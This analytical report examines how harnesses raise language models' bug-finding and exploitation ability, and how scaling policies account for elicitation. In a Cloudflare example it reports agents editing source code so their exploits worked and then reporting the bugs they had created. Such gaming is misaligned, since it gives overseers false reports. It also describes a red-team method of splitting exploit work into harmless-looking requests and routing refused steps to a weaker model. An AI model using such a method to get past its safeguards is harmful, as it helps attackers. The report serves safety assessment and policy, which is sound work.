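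Developers can inflate uplift by adjusting a harness to the test. Each time they look at the scores and change a prompt, the harness fits those particular tasks a little better, even if nobody trains the model on them. Qian and colleagues limited this by showing builders only 5% of the questions, and scores on that sample were on average two points higher than the final ones. The totals suggest that the final test also included the sample, but 5% of the questions could not have produced most of the gain. Tuning can also distort the interaction between harness and model. If developers tune a harness on one model and then try it on another, the first model has an advantage unrelated to its capability.

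Contamination, in which a model has been trained on a test's answers, can make harnesses look less important than they are. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on a public test, and a model that has memorised the answers will score well in any harness, so its uplift will be small. GAIA's practice questions and answers are public, and Starace planned a check on questions with secret answers but did not carry it out. A harness with web access creates the opposite problem, since the agent may find the answers online, which inflates the measured uplift. Terminal-Bench's organisers penalise entries that look up answers this way.

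Small samples limit what even a careful study can show. With 18 tasks, one extra success moves the score by almost 6 points. Starace intended to test whether planning helps with documents, but only 16 of the 139 questions included a document, and some models answered all of theirs correctly without a plan. Repeating each question three times shows how consistent a model is, but it does not make up for having few questions.

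Reporting the gap between the best and worst harness also adds bias. The gap can't be negative, so chance alone will produce one even when the harnesses perform equally well, and it tends to grow with the number of harnesses. In Starace's data, GPT-5.5 has a 4-point gap on the easier questions, with a confidence interval entirely above zero, yet no two of the three harnesses differ reliably. The same bias affects the ranges Guo and colleagues report, because some models in their collection have six harnesses and others only two or three.

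Interactions need more data than simple uplifts because they combine the random error of four scores instead of two. If each model–harness pair attempts a separate set of 50 tasks and succeeds about half the time, the margin of error is about 20 points for one model's uplift and 28 points for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's margin to 10 points would take about 380 tasks for each pair. Using the same tasks for every pair would reduce that number, since some tasks are hard for every pair. A convincing test of whether bug-hunting harnesses matter less for better models could still require hundreds of separate flaws that none of the models had seen before.

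## What harnesses add to bug-finding

The published tests of bug-hunting harnesses are far smaller than that, and people who describe them often conflate four abilities. The first is finding a flaw, which means identifying the faulty code and explaining what is wrong. The second is proving the flaw by producing a proof of concept that makes the program misbehave. The third is exploiting the flaw, which means turning the misbehaviour into something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine, and often requires combining several flaws. The fourth is carrying out a long intrusion, moving from machine to machine through a whole network. A harness may help a great deal with one of these and very little with another.

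### One flaw in several versions

The most direct evidence that a harness can make up for a weaker model comes from a small experiment in spring 2026. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo tested six models on variants of a single known flaw. Each harness test had ten runs, and Iozzo counted it as a success only if the model found the flaw in more than half of them.

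Two of the variants were compiled programs, which are harder to analyse than readable source code. Four open-weight models missed both when run in plain Claude Code. In a recent version of IronCurtain, Provos's open-source harness, three of the models found both and the fourth, DeepSeek, found one.

Iozzo concludes that open-weight models trail Anthropic's Opus on the harder variants, but that a good harness closes most of the gap. One open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, matched Opus on every variant. It has the same base model as GLM-5, so Iozzo attributes its strength to post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent. A developer can apparently close some of the gap through post-training, without changing the harness.

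The 50% rule may make the harness's effect look sharper than it was, because a fairly modest improvement can turn a miss into a success. A model that finds the flaw 40% of the time would pass a ten-run test about one time in six, and a model that finds it 60% of the time would fail more than a third of the time. Still, luck alone is very unlikely to explain four models going from none to seven.

Iozzo's own, more serious caveat is that the guidance added to the harness described patterns close to the flaw, which gave the models something like a hint. Someone looking for unknown flaws can write such specific guidance only about familiar kinds of flaw. A fairer test would use guidance written by someone who had never seen the flaws, and it would include many flaws, because a result on one is weak evidence about the rest.

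### Reading the right function and searching a whole codebase

A model finds a flaw much more easily when it is given the faulty code directly. In the best-known reproduction of Mythos Preview's discoveries, described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the functions containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave them to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort is the chief scientist of Aisle, a company that sells automated bug-finding. Each model got one request, with some background and sometimes a hint, and had no tools.

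All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The old OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on how very large numbers wrap around, and only GPT-OSS-120b explained it completely. Qwen3 32B assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but declared the OpenBSD code secure.

Fort also gave seven of the models the repaired FreeBSD function. In 13 of 19 runs, they reported a flaw that was no longer there. Freshly repaired code is probably harder to judge than ordinary sound code, so the rate would be lower in a normal scan. But a large codebase has many thousands of functions, nearly all of them sound, and a model that often reports flaws in sound code would produce so many false reports that a real flaw would be hard to find.

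Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a full scan, and argues that a good harness would narrow the search to the right function. That is plausible, but the experiment did not include a harness, so it does not measure how much one helps. Aisle's commercial system does search whole codebases. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published FreeBSD flaws for Aisle and three for Anthropic in the same release cycle. The tie shows that a company without Mythos Preview can keep up on one codebase, but not that open-weight models are enough, because Aisle uses models from several companies, including Anthropic.

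Provos ran both kinds of test. In the OpenBSD reproduction, he pointed IronCurtain at networking code that he had added himself in 1998 and knew contained the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the flaw by reading the code, but the harness's container could not start OpenBSD, so the proof came only later, when he steered a model by hand.

He then improved the harness and used it on whole codebases. An orchestrating agent decides which specialist agent to start next. It works from a journal where the specialists record their hypotheses and results, and it never reads the source code itself. Each specialist starts with a fresh context and reads what it needs from disk, so the whole investigation doesn't have to fit in one agent's context.

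IronCurtain found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. For one of them, Provos kept the same harness but switched the model to GLM-5.1, which found an 18-year-old flaw in how a library reserves memory and produced a proof of concept. Over five runs, GLM-5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Anthropic's models. Its tokens are cheaper, so an investigation cost about the same as the $30 Provos paid with Sonnet, and much less than the $150 he paid with Opus.

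This shows that an open-weight model in a good harness can find a serious, previously unknown flaw in a whole library. Provos did not run GLM-5.1 without IronCurtain, and nobody knows how many flaws it missed, so the result does not measure how much the harness helped.

### Cheap models that read everything

Revelio (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a harness from the University of California, Berkeley, has better numbers. It separates suspecting a flaw from confirming one. A cheap model reads every source file in a C or C++ project several times, each time with a different question, and lists everything that might be a memory error. The list can include many false alarms. The harness then discards duplicates and suspected errors that no outside input could reach, and ranks the rest.

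A stronger model takes the most promising suspected flaws and tries to build an input that triggers each one. It must use entry points the project already provides for testing, so it can't invent an unrealistic situation. Revelio reports a flaw only if a memory-error detector detects an error in the running program. In the main tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the code and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to confirm the suspected flaws. Both models were publicly available.

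Hou and colleagues ran Revelio on projects that automated tools had already been testing with large numbers of inputs for five to eight years. It found 19 previously unknown memory flaws for about $300, taking roughly an hour per project. The paper reports that the flaws were in seven projects, but the team's post, *Revelio*, lists nine, at a cost of $18 to $46 per project.

They also compared Revelio with general coding agents on 100 projects from CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source software. At a similar cost, Revelio found 175 flaws, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found 55, Codex with GPT-5.5 found 39, and an agent called Sorcar with Opus 4.7 found 31. Revelio had no false positives, while the others had many. The Revelio harness used two weaker models, yet it found more than three times as many flaws as the best of the general agents.

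A general coding agent is a weak baseline, so the comparison is limited evidence for harnesses. Another bug-hunting harness with the same two models would probably have narrowed the gap. The comparison also covered only hosted models. Hou and colleagues report that the advantage held across a range of underlying models.

Much of what such harnesses add is thoroughness. Cloudflare estimates that one session of a coding agent usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line codebase before its memory fills up. Strong models also tend to stop early. According to Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026), when given simple prompts, Opus 4.7 stopped while easy flaws remained, but a short script that prompted it to review one file at a time kept it working.

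PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, describes a test in which thoroughness mattered more than the choice of model. The researcher Eddie Zhang had found a flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. The flaw was unpublished, so it could not have been in any model's training data. An autonomous agent called Strix missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and frontier models found it only some of the time. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, using a simple harness that went through the code file by file. Almost every model identified the flaw once the review reached the right file. The full review took 120 million tokens, which Zhang could afford because a local model costs little to run beyond electricity.

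Smaller models also need the work divided for them. In *Beyond Fable*, the German security firm SRLabs reports that the open-weight model Gemma 4 produced incomplete results from one large prompt but usable findings when the firm split the job into six focused tasks. SRLabs then had Claude write the tasks from only a list of file names and had Qwen, another open-weight model, carry them out. Qwen produced more findings than either hosted model did with a single prompt, though more of them may be false.

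### What stronger models no longer need

Better models seem to need less advice from a harness about what to look for, and the best evidence for this is a study of four models in one harness.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) used DeepSec, an open-source harness from the web company Vercel, on a production codebase whose flaws were not yet public. DeepSec screens the code automatically and passes suspicious files, about 150 in this case, to the model. The agent searches a real codebase, but the harness determines where it looks. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal prompt with a carefully engineered one that also included a map of function calls and the flow of outside input. They ran each version twice and gave more weight to severe flaws.

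| Model | Change in weighted yield with the better prompt and map |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, small and open-weight | +86% |
| GLM-5.1, mid-tier and open-weight | +36% |
| Composer-2.5, strong and cheap | +20% |
| GPT-5.5, frontier | +2% |

GPT-5.5's 2% gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The effect was in the same direction on a set of known flaws from CyberGym. Both versions of the harness screened files and checked each finding a second time in the same way, so the 2% measures what a better prompt and a map added for GPT-5.5, not the value of the whole harness. The better prompt without the map improved results for all four models, most of all for GLM-5.1.

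The security company Winfunc noticed the same change. It used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in NGINX, a widely used web server. F5, which maintains NGINX, has credited a Winfunc researcher with reporting flaws, according to the vulnerability database GCVE. PentesterLab reports that earlier versions of Winfunc's harness needed detailed instructions on how to trace outside input through a program and check whether an attacker could reach a suspicious line. Current models do much of that reasoning themselves, so Winfunc is removing the instructions. Its harness still coordinates jobs, removes duplicates and validates findings. Winfunc's models were open-weight, so attackers using recent open-weight models, not just hosted ones, need a less sophisticated harness than before.

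Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that Cloudflare connected a conventional code-analysis tool to its harness, but in a month of runs the bug-hunting agents never used it. They read and ran the code instead. The same agents requested missing resources, such as a particular build environment or a virtual machine, 25,472 times. Strong models evidently still have a use for harnesses, though more as a source of access and equipment than of advice.

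The choice of model still matters when the harness is fixed, though testers disagree about how much. Hacktron, a security company, used its own harness to have eight models search an open-source web application for flaws patched after the models were trained. Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models* puts the open-weight models narrowly behind the best hosted ones. In Vercel's *Everything hackable will get hacked*, DeepSec's creator describes OpenAI's Sol 5.6 as "much smarter" than Kimi K3, the best open-weight model without safeguards against offensive work. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that frontier models made few false reports but did not stand out for the number of flaws they found, and that some models did about as well for a tenth of the price.

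Models also find different flaws. Of the 265 confirmed flaws in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the best single configuration found 60% over two runs, and 14% turned up with only one model. Cloudflare says one run of its original bug-hunting skill found about half of what several runs would have. Someone without access to the best model can make up some of the difference by running several cheaper models repeatedly, if they have a way to sort the real findings from the false ones.

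### From a suspicion to a proof

Proving a flaw is a stricter test because the program either misbehaves or it doesn't. In the CyberGym benchmark, an agent must build an input that triggers a real flaw in the old version of a program but not in the repaired one. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) ran twelve open-weight configurations in one harness on ten of these tasks, three times each. All the models were small enough for a laboratory to run on its own machines.

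In almost every run, the model identified the vulnerable function and the missing check. Failures came later, when the model had to turn a correct analysis into a file with every byte correct, or when it learned nothing from a rejected attempt. On the tasks that separated good configurations from bad ones, no model with fewer than 27 billion parameters succeeded. The study could not measure uplift because it used only one harness, but its results suggest that better feedback to the agent might help as much as a larger model would.

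Larger open-weight models can do far better in a specialised harness. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) announced a score of 88.45% on CyberGym's 1,507 flaws, then the highest on the leaderboard. The company's harness coordinates more than 100 agents and uses a mix of frontier and smaller models. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS later reached 93.63% with the open-weight GLM-5.2 in a system based on how its own attack-testing team works. Neither company tested the same models in a plain harness on this benchmark, so the scores don't show how much the harnesses contributed.

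CyberGym is also easier than it sounds. In the version NSFOCUS used, the agent starts with a short description of a known flaw. All the flaws are public, so a model may have read about the fix during training. Microsoft avoided that problem in a separate test on private software with 21 planted flaws, and its harness found all of them with no false positives. An open-weight model would have to pass a similar test before its CyberGym score would be good evidence that it can find flaws nobody has described.

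Revelio's comparison on 100 CyberGym projects is the best available measure of how much a harness helps agents prove that flaws are real. Its agents had to find the flaws as well as prove them, and it counted only the flaws it had demonstrated. Cloudflare has no such figure, but says its harness's findings improved most when it gave the bug-hunting agents a sandbox where they could crash programs. A harness also has to stop agents from cheating. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their exploits work, then reported the bugs they had just created. The company now runs every proof against an untouched copy of the code.

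### Exploits and long intrusions

The evidence that the model matters more than the harness is strongest where an attacker has to combine several flaws. In early 2026 Cloudflare used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own codebases and ran other frontier models in the same harness. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs", and their reasoning sometimes went further than Cloudflare had expected. But they would describe an interesting flaw, explain why it mattered and stop without establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws that would normally sit in a backlog into one serious attack.

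Cloudflare published no counts and said a clean comparison with earlier models would be difficult. It had also used Mythos Preview to adapt the harness to that model's strengths, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. Even so, its account is consistent with the finding by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues that Mythos Preview stood out for building complete attacks.

Fort's tests support the same conclusion, although he is more optimistic about small models. When he explained which defences FreeBSD had in place, the models gave sensible assessments of whether an attacker could exploit the flaw and how. A real attack also had to fit into a very small space, and none of the models found Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed alternatives that Fort found plausible but did not test. He accepts that a model like Mythos Preview "genuinely separates" from the rest in inventing this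 kind of step, but expects tools and repeated attempts to narrow the gap.

No experiment described here ran the same model in two harnesses and counted complete exploits, so how much a harness helps with exploitation is unknown. IronCurtain's published workflow stops at discovery and proof. Provos has elsewhere used open-weight models to produce a working exploit, which shows that exploitation is possible but doesn't establish a success rate.

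The best evidence on long intrusions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier hosted ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. Each short task tested a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart, and the models had five attempts at each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The simulated attack that AISI describes in detail has 32 steps, spans about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

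| Open-weight model | Comparable hosted model on the short tasks | Comparable hosted model on the 32-step attack | Cost of a full attack run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | About $1.19 |

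A full attack run with either Opus model cost about $85. The gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI tried again.

Open-weight models trailed the hosted models of late 2025 and early 2026 by 4 to 7 months, but they may not match Mythos Preview on the same schedule. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps it saw in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

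Real intrusions are harder in some ways than AISI's simulations. AISI describes its simulated networks as small and undefended, so nobody watches for suspicious activity or shuts the attacker out. The attacker also starts inside the network. AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks and treats the simulations as weaker evidence.

AISI did not design special prompts or harnesses to get the most out of the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for the next step, in which case a harness would probably help little. Or it may have lost track of a long plan, a problem that harness designers already know how to reduce. PentesterLab describes how the security firm Securifera stores scans, failed attempts and possible routes of attack outside the model, so an agent can look them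 up hours later. AISI's tests don't measure how far GLM-5.2 would get with that kind of support.

### When an open-weight model can replace a restricted one

None of these experiments compared an open-weight model in a good harness with Mythos Preview in an equally good one. Iozzo compared open-weight models with Opus, which is publicly available, and Revelio was also tested against public models. Cloudflare did test Mythos Preview, but only against other frontier models, and it gave no numbers. Any conclusion about whether an open-weight model in a good harness can substitute for Mythos Preview has to combine results from different tests.

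There is a good case that harnesses help find memory errors in source code that the user can compile and run. In IronCurtain, GLM-5.1 did this on a whole library, and a crash detector can filter out false reports however many the model makes. This takes more tokens, more runs and a large model. Small models that fit on a laboratory's own machines can often locate a flaw but are much less reliable at proving it.

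Zhang's test showed that open-weight models can also find other kinds of flaws. Without an automatic check, however, someone has to sort the real findings from the false ones. This work falls on defenders who send reports to maintainers, and on attackers who can't try each finding on a copy of the target.

An open-weight model looks like a poor replacement when the task is to combine several small flaws into one working attack on well-defended software, or to carry an intrusion through a large network. Mythos Preview's advantage was clearest in combining flaws, and GLM-5.2 completed about a third of the steps in AISI's simulation of a network intrusion. Human help could change this, since an expert who can plan the attack may need a model only to find the flaws.

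The evidence is weakest on how much harnesses help with these harder jobs. AISI could test this by running GLM-5.2 on the 32-step attack twice, once in its usual setup and once in a harness that records the plan and every failed attempt. If the model got well beyond step 11 with the better harness, restricting the strongest models would give defenders less time than the 4-to-7-month gap suggests. If it stalled at the same step, the limit would probably be in its weights, and attackers would have to wait for a better open-weight model.

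## How companies' scaling policies count harnesses

If a better harness can make a released model dangerous, the model's developer needs to allow for that before release and notice when it happens. The largest developers have published rules, known as scaling policies, that tie safeguards to what their models can do. These policies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. The developer tests a model, compares the results with the thresholds and decides what protection the model needs. The test runs in a harness, and a poor harness can make the model look safer than it is. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability.

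### What the policies ask of a test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one for the automation of research. None covers hacking, so a harness cannot take Claude over a threshold in this policy by making it better at finding bugs, however large the improvement. The changelog lists no cyber threshold added or removed since the policy was rewritten in February, so Anthropic must have based its April decision to restrict Mythos Preview on something else.

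Anthropic's thresholds describe "AI systems", which could include a harness, but its reporting duties concern models. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with evaluations of "each in-scope model". Outside the changelog, the policy has no rule on harnesses or elicitation. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

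OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Cybersecurity is one of the framework's three tracked categories. OpenAI tells its evaluators to approximate what the expected attacker could get out of the model by using the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds (OpenAI's word for harnesses) available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also consider further training, since an attacker could do the same. OpenAI regards the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities because harnesses keep improving.

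Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, also has a cyber threshold. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert level below that threshold, so it should be alerted before a model becomes dangerous. It aims to test models with suitable scaffolding, so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with them.

| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
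|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer assess the model or the pair? | Mainly the model | The model, and OpenAI's own agents if they substantially advance the frontier | The model, with scaffolding others are likely to use |
| How strong must the test harness be? | No rule | The best available | Appropriate to the model |
| Is there a margin for later improvements? | No fixed margin | No number, but results count as a lower bound | An alert level below the threshold |
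| Does a new outside harness trigger reassessment? | No, though the next Risk Report could cover it | Only if OpenAI judges it necessary | No specific trigger, though testing can become more frequent |
| Does publishing a harness need its own review? | No rule | No rule for code released without a model | No rule |

OpenAI sets the highest standard for the test harness, but "best available" gives the evaluator a lot of discretion. The best general coding agent and the best specialised bug-finding tool can give very different results, as Revelio's lead over the general agents showed. The best harness may also belong to a company that keeps it private. Google DeepMind's wording is looser still, since a developer could defend almost any competent harness as "appropriate".

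OpenAI comes closest to assessing a model–harness pair. Its framework applies to new agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, including important agents used only inside the company, and to major changes in how it deploys an existing model. If OpenAI built a bug-hunting product that went well beyond its earlier systems, the product would need an assessment even if it used an old model. The same rule probably would not apply if OpenAI published the harness's source code for others to connect to a model.

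Anthropic has published code for a harness. Its policy says a Risk Report will cover the company's "models and actions" up to a given date, and publishing a harness is clearly an action. Anthropic could therefore discuss the release in a report, but only afterward, and it doesn't have to. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but releasing a repository that contains no model doesn't clearly count as either.

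Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relies on its scaling policy alone. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements that go beyond its policy, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for cyber offence. Anthropic also restricts hacking through its usage policy and the safeguards on its hosted models. But its scaling policy sets no level of hacking ability that an outsider could use to ask whether Claude, in a particular harness, has reached it.

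### The retesting rule Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to treat better elicitation as a reason to test a model again. Under the first version of its policy, from September 2023, it reassessed models every three months to catch improvements made after training. It also set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and tried to keep a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the next dangerous level.

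The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in how efficiently developers use it. If a developer triples its computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. With a sixfold buffer, a model that passed should have needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

Anthropic loosened these rules in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training and elicitation. The company said the three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. It replaced the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer with a promise to match the efforts it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how later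 research would affect the results. It did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to support a precise buffer.

That rule lasted through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025. Evaluators had to consider scaffolding, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar because it had no better way to measure improvements in elicitation. A model could therefore become due for retesting even if its weights had not changed.

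Anthropic dropped the rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its main argument, which had little to do with harnesses, was that the danger from AI depends on every developer, so a company that paused alone might leave the lead to less careful competitors. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* contrasts this with the original policy, in which Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

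Every Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, so each model is discussed at least every six months, which is no slower than the old schedule. But Anthropic can meet that requirement with existing test results. Under the old rule, the passage of time, and the better harnesses that came with it, was a reason to run new tests. Now Anthropic reports its evidence and decides for itself whether that evidence is out of date.

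Anthropic had good reason to drop the sixfold buffer. A single technique with a compute-equivalent gain above 20, like many of those Williams and colleagues cite, would exceed it, and training compute is a poor measure of what tools add. Anthropic could have replaced the buffer with a margin based on how much harnesses had improved its older models, but the current policy has no margin.

Precise rules also made Anthropic's failures visible. In a review of its first year under the policy, still on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or asking the model to reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models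 to be low, and began tracking such gaps. Version 3.4 contains no elicitation requirement, so nobody could write a similar review of elicitation under it.

### The harnesses behind the published results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how the company tests models' hacking ability. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. Fable and Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards. The card covers cyber tests and the scaling policy in separate chapters.

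| Test | Task | Conditions | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | The benchmark authors' harness, up to 300 turns | 222 complete exploits in 410 runs |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit flaws in 228 open-source projects | An entry point for testing, no clues about the flaw | Top score on 17 of about 830 entry points |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into working exploits | Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox | 245 exploits in 250 trials |
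| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws | A limit of two or six hours | More exploits than Mythos 5 |

None of these four descriptions mentions the Defending Code Reference Harness, which Anthropic had published about three months earlier. For ExploitBench, Anthropic says it used the "static, uniform harness provided by the authors rather than a native harness". A uniform harness is sensible for comparing models, because each one is tested under the same conditions. It is less suitable for judging how dangerous a model could become, since an attacker will look for the harness that suits the model best.

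The ExploitBench test included one small harness change. In half the runs, the software prompted the model to continue whenever it gave up early. The model reached an average of 12.61 intermediate goals in those runs, compared with 11.80 in the others, an increase of about 7%. An attacker could make the same change with a few lines of code. The card has no comparable figure for a full multi-agent harness like the published one.

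Some of the tests could barely detect such an improvement. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of the Firefox trials, so a better harness could add at most two percentage points. OSS-Fuzz leaves more room for improvement. Mythos 5.1 and the less restricted Opus 5 found flaws at nearly the same rate, 78.7% and 79.4%, but Mythos reached the top score for exploitation on 17 targets and Opus on four. Running Opus 5 in several harnesses on this test would show whether a better harness could close the gap in exploitation. Anthropic would learn much more about the risk of publishing a harness from that experiment than from another comparison of models in the same harness.

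Anthropic has used other arrangements for earlier models. For Opus 5, it reported five cyber evaluations, along with the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks. In April, the claims that led to Mythos Preview's restriction already depended on a harness. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in that model's system card, Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and write proofs of concept "in an agentic harness with minimal human steering".

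Anthropic does treat harnesses as a threat to its safeguards. The September card's definition of jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, includes "custom harnesses, and multi-agent pipelines". The company rates a jailbreak's severity partly by how much more it lets attackers do than the tools they already have. An outside harness that got around Fable's safeguards to make it write attacks would therefore get a severity rating, but a harness that made Mythos better at the same work without getting around any safeguard would not.

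Tests by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, show why these two cases are hard to separate. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for known flaws, and never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, they split the job into requests that looked defensive or educational and hid the overall goal. In four of those sessions, they got an exploit by using a weaker model for the steps Fable would not do. Anthropic stresses that this took a lot of manual work, was specific to each task and always depended on the second model for the critical steps. But dividing up a job and sending each part to a suitable model is what a harness does, and the manual effort would be much less of an obstacle if someone automated the testers' work.

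The risk of underestimating a model because of its tools also applies to biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and quotes its account of a biology trial. Teams reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed at least partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" rather than the model's ability. A better harness might remove some of those problems. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic never specifies what result would have crossed it. Mowshowitz also expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses, and doubts that this kind of trial would give advance warning.

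Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar gap in its chapter on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals of their own. One of the four limitations it lists is that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". None of the four headings mentions a sudden change from a new harness.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger of the company's two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before the models' weights were released in 2025. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They also looked at how much scaffolding and repeated attempts could add to its performance. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below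 the company's "High" threshold in both areas, and OpenAI released the weights.

OpenAI's approach suited an open-weight release because attackers would be free to do the same things. But the result depended on the techniques of 2025, and the company could not test the model in harnesses that did not exist yet.

### Two outside standards

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published guidance on elicitation in 2024 that separates real failures from spurious ones. A failure is spurious if a modest amount of extra work could fix it, as when the model refuses the task, puts its answer in the wrong format or misuses a tool it could easily have learned to use. A real failure comes from something the model cannot do, such as working out the next step of an attack. METR advises evaluators to improve the agent on one set of tasks, test it on another, and then read the failures to see which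 kind they are. It also advises them to leave a margin for improvements that other people may make later.

Distinguishing spurious failures from real ones would have helped in several of the tests described so far. If GLM-5.2 stalled in the AI Security Institute's simulated attack because it lost track of its plan, the failure was spurious, since a harness can store the plan. In the biology trial, evaluators using METR's approach would set aside the problems with tools and estimate how the teams might have done without them. The method relies on judgement, and a developer that wants to release its model has an interest in classifying failures as real. Publishing a sample of the failed runs would let others check the classifications.

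The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, has more detailed elicitation rules than any of the three company policies. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including suitable scaffolding, tools and computing power during use. Its elicitation must at least match what the attackers it is worried about could do. It must also match how people are likely to use the model, based on the systems the developer plans to offer and those it knows others have built around similar models. Cyber offence is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

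A developer could hardly comply with the last of those elicitation rules by testing a new model's bug-hunting in a plain coding agent if it knew that specialised harnesses were in common use. A developer that had published such a harness itself would certainly know this. The Code also calls for safety margins that allow for under-elicitation and improvements after the assessment, but it doesn't set their size.

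The Code also requires a signatory to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include access to new tools, more computing power during use, and a material change in the systems people build with the model. For its most capable models, the signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months. As a written standard, the Code contains most of what Anthropic's policy has lost since 2025.

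### What an attacker could do with a given budget

Goemans and colleagues want developers to ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model over a given period. Companies already do something like this in places. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Participants in the November biology trial had 16 hours, and 13 of the 16 people on one task and 14 of the 16 on the other said they could not have finished in that time without Mythos 5.2. These are the participants' own estimates, but they do concern specific people working to a set deadline.

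For bug-hunting, a developer could describe two or three kinds of attacker and report how often each could produce a working attack on current software. One might be a single person with $1,000, a week and any harness that is free to download. Another might be a criminal group with ten programmers, $100,000 and three months to build its own harness. An outside team could challenge the result for the first attacker with the same $1,000 budget.

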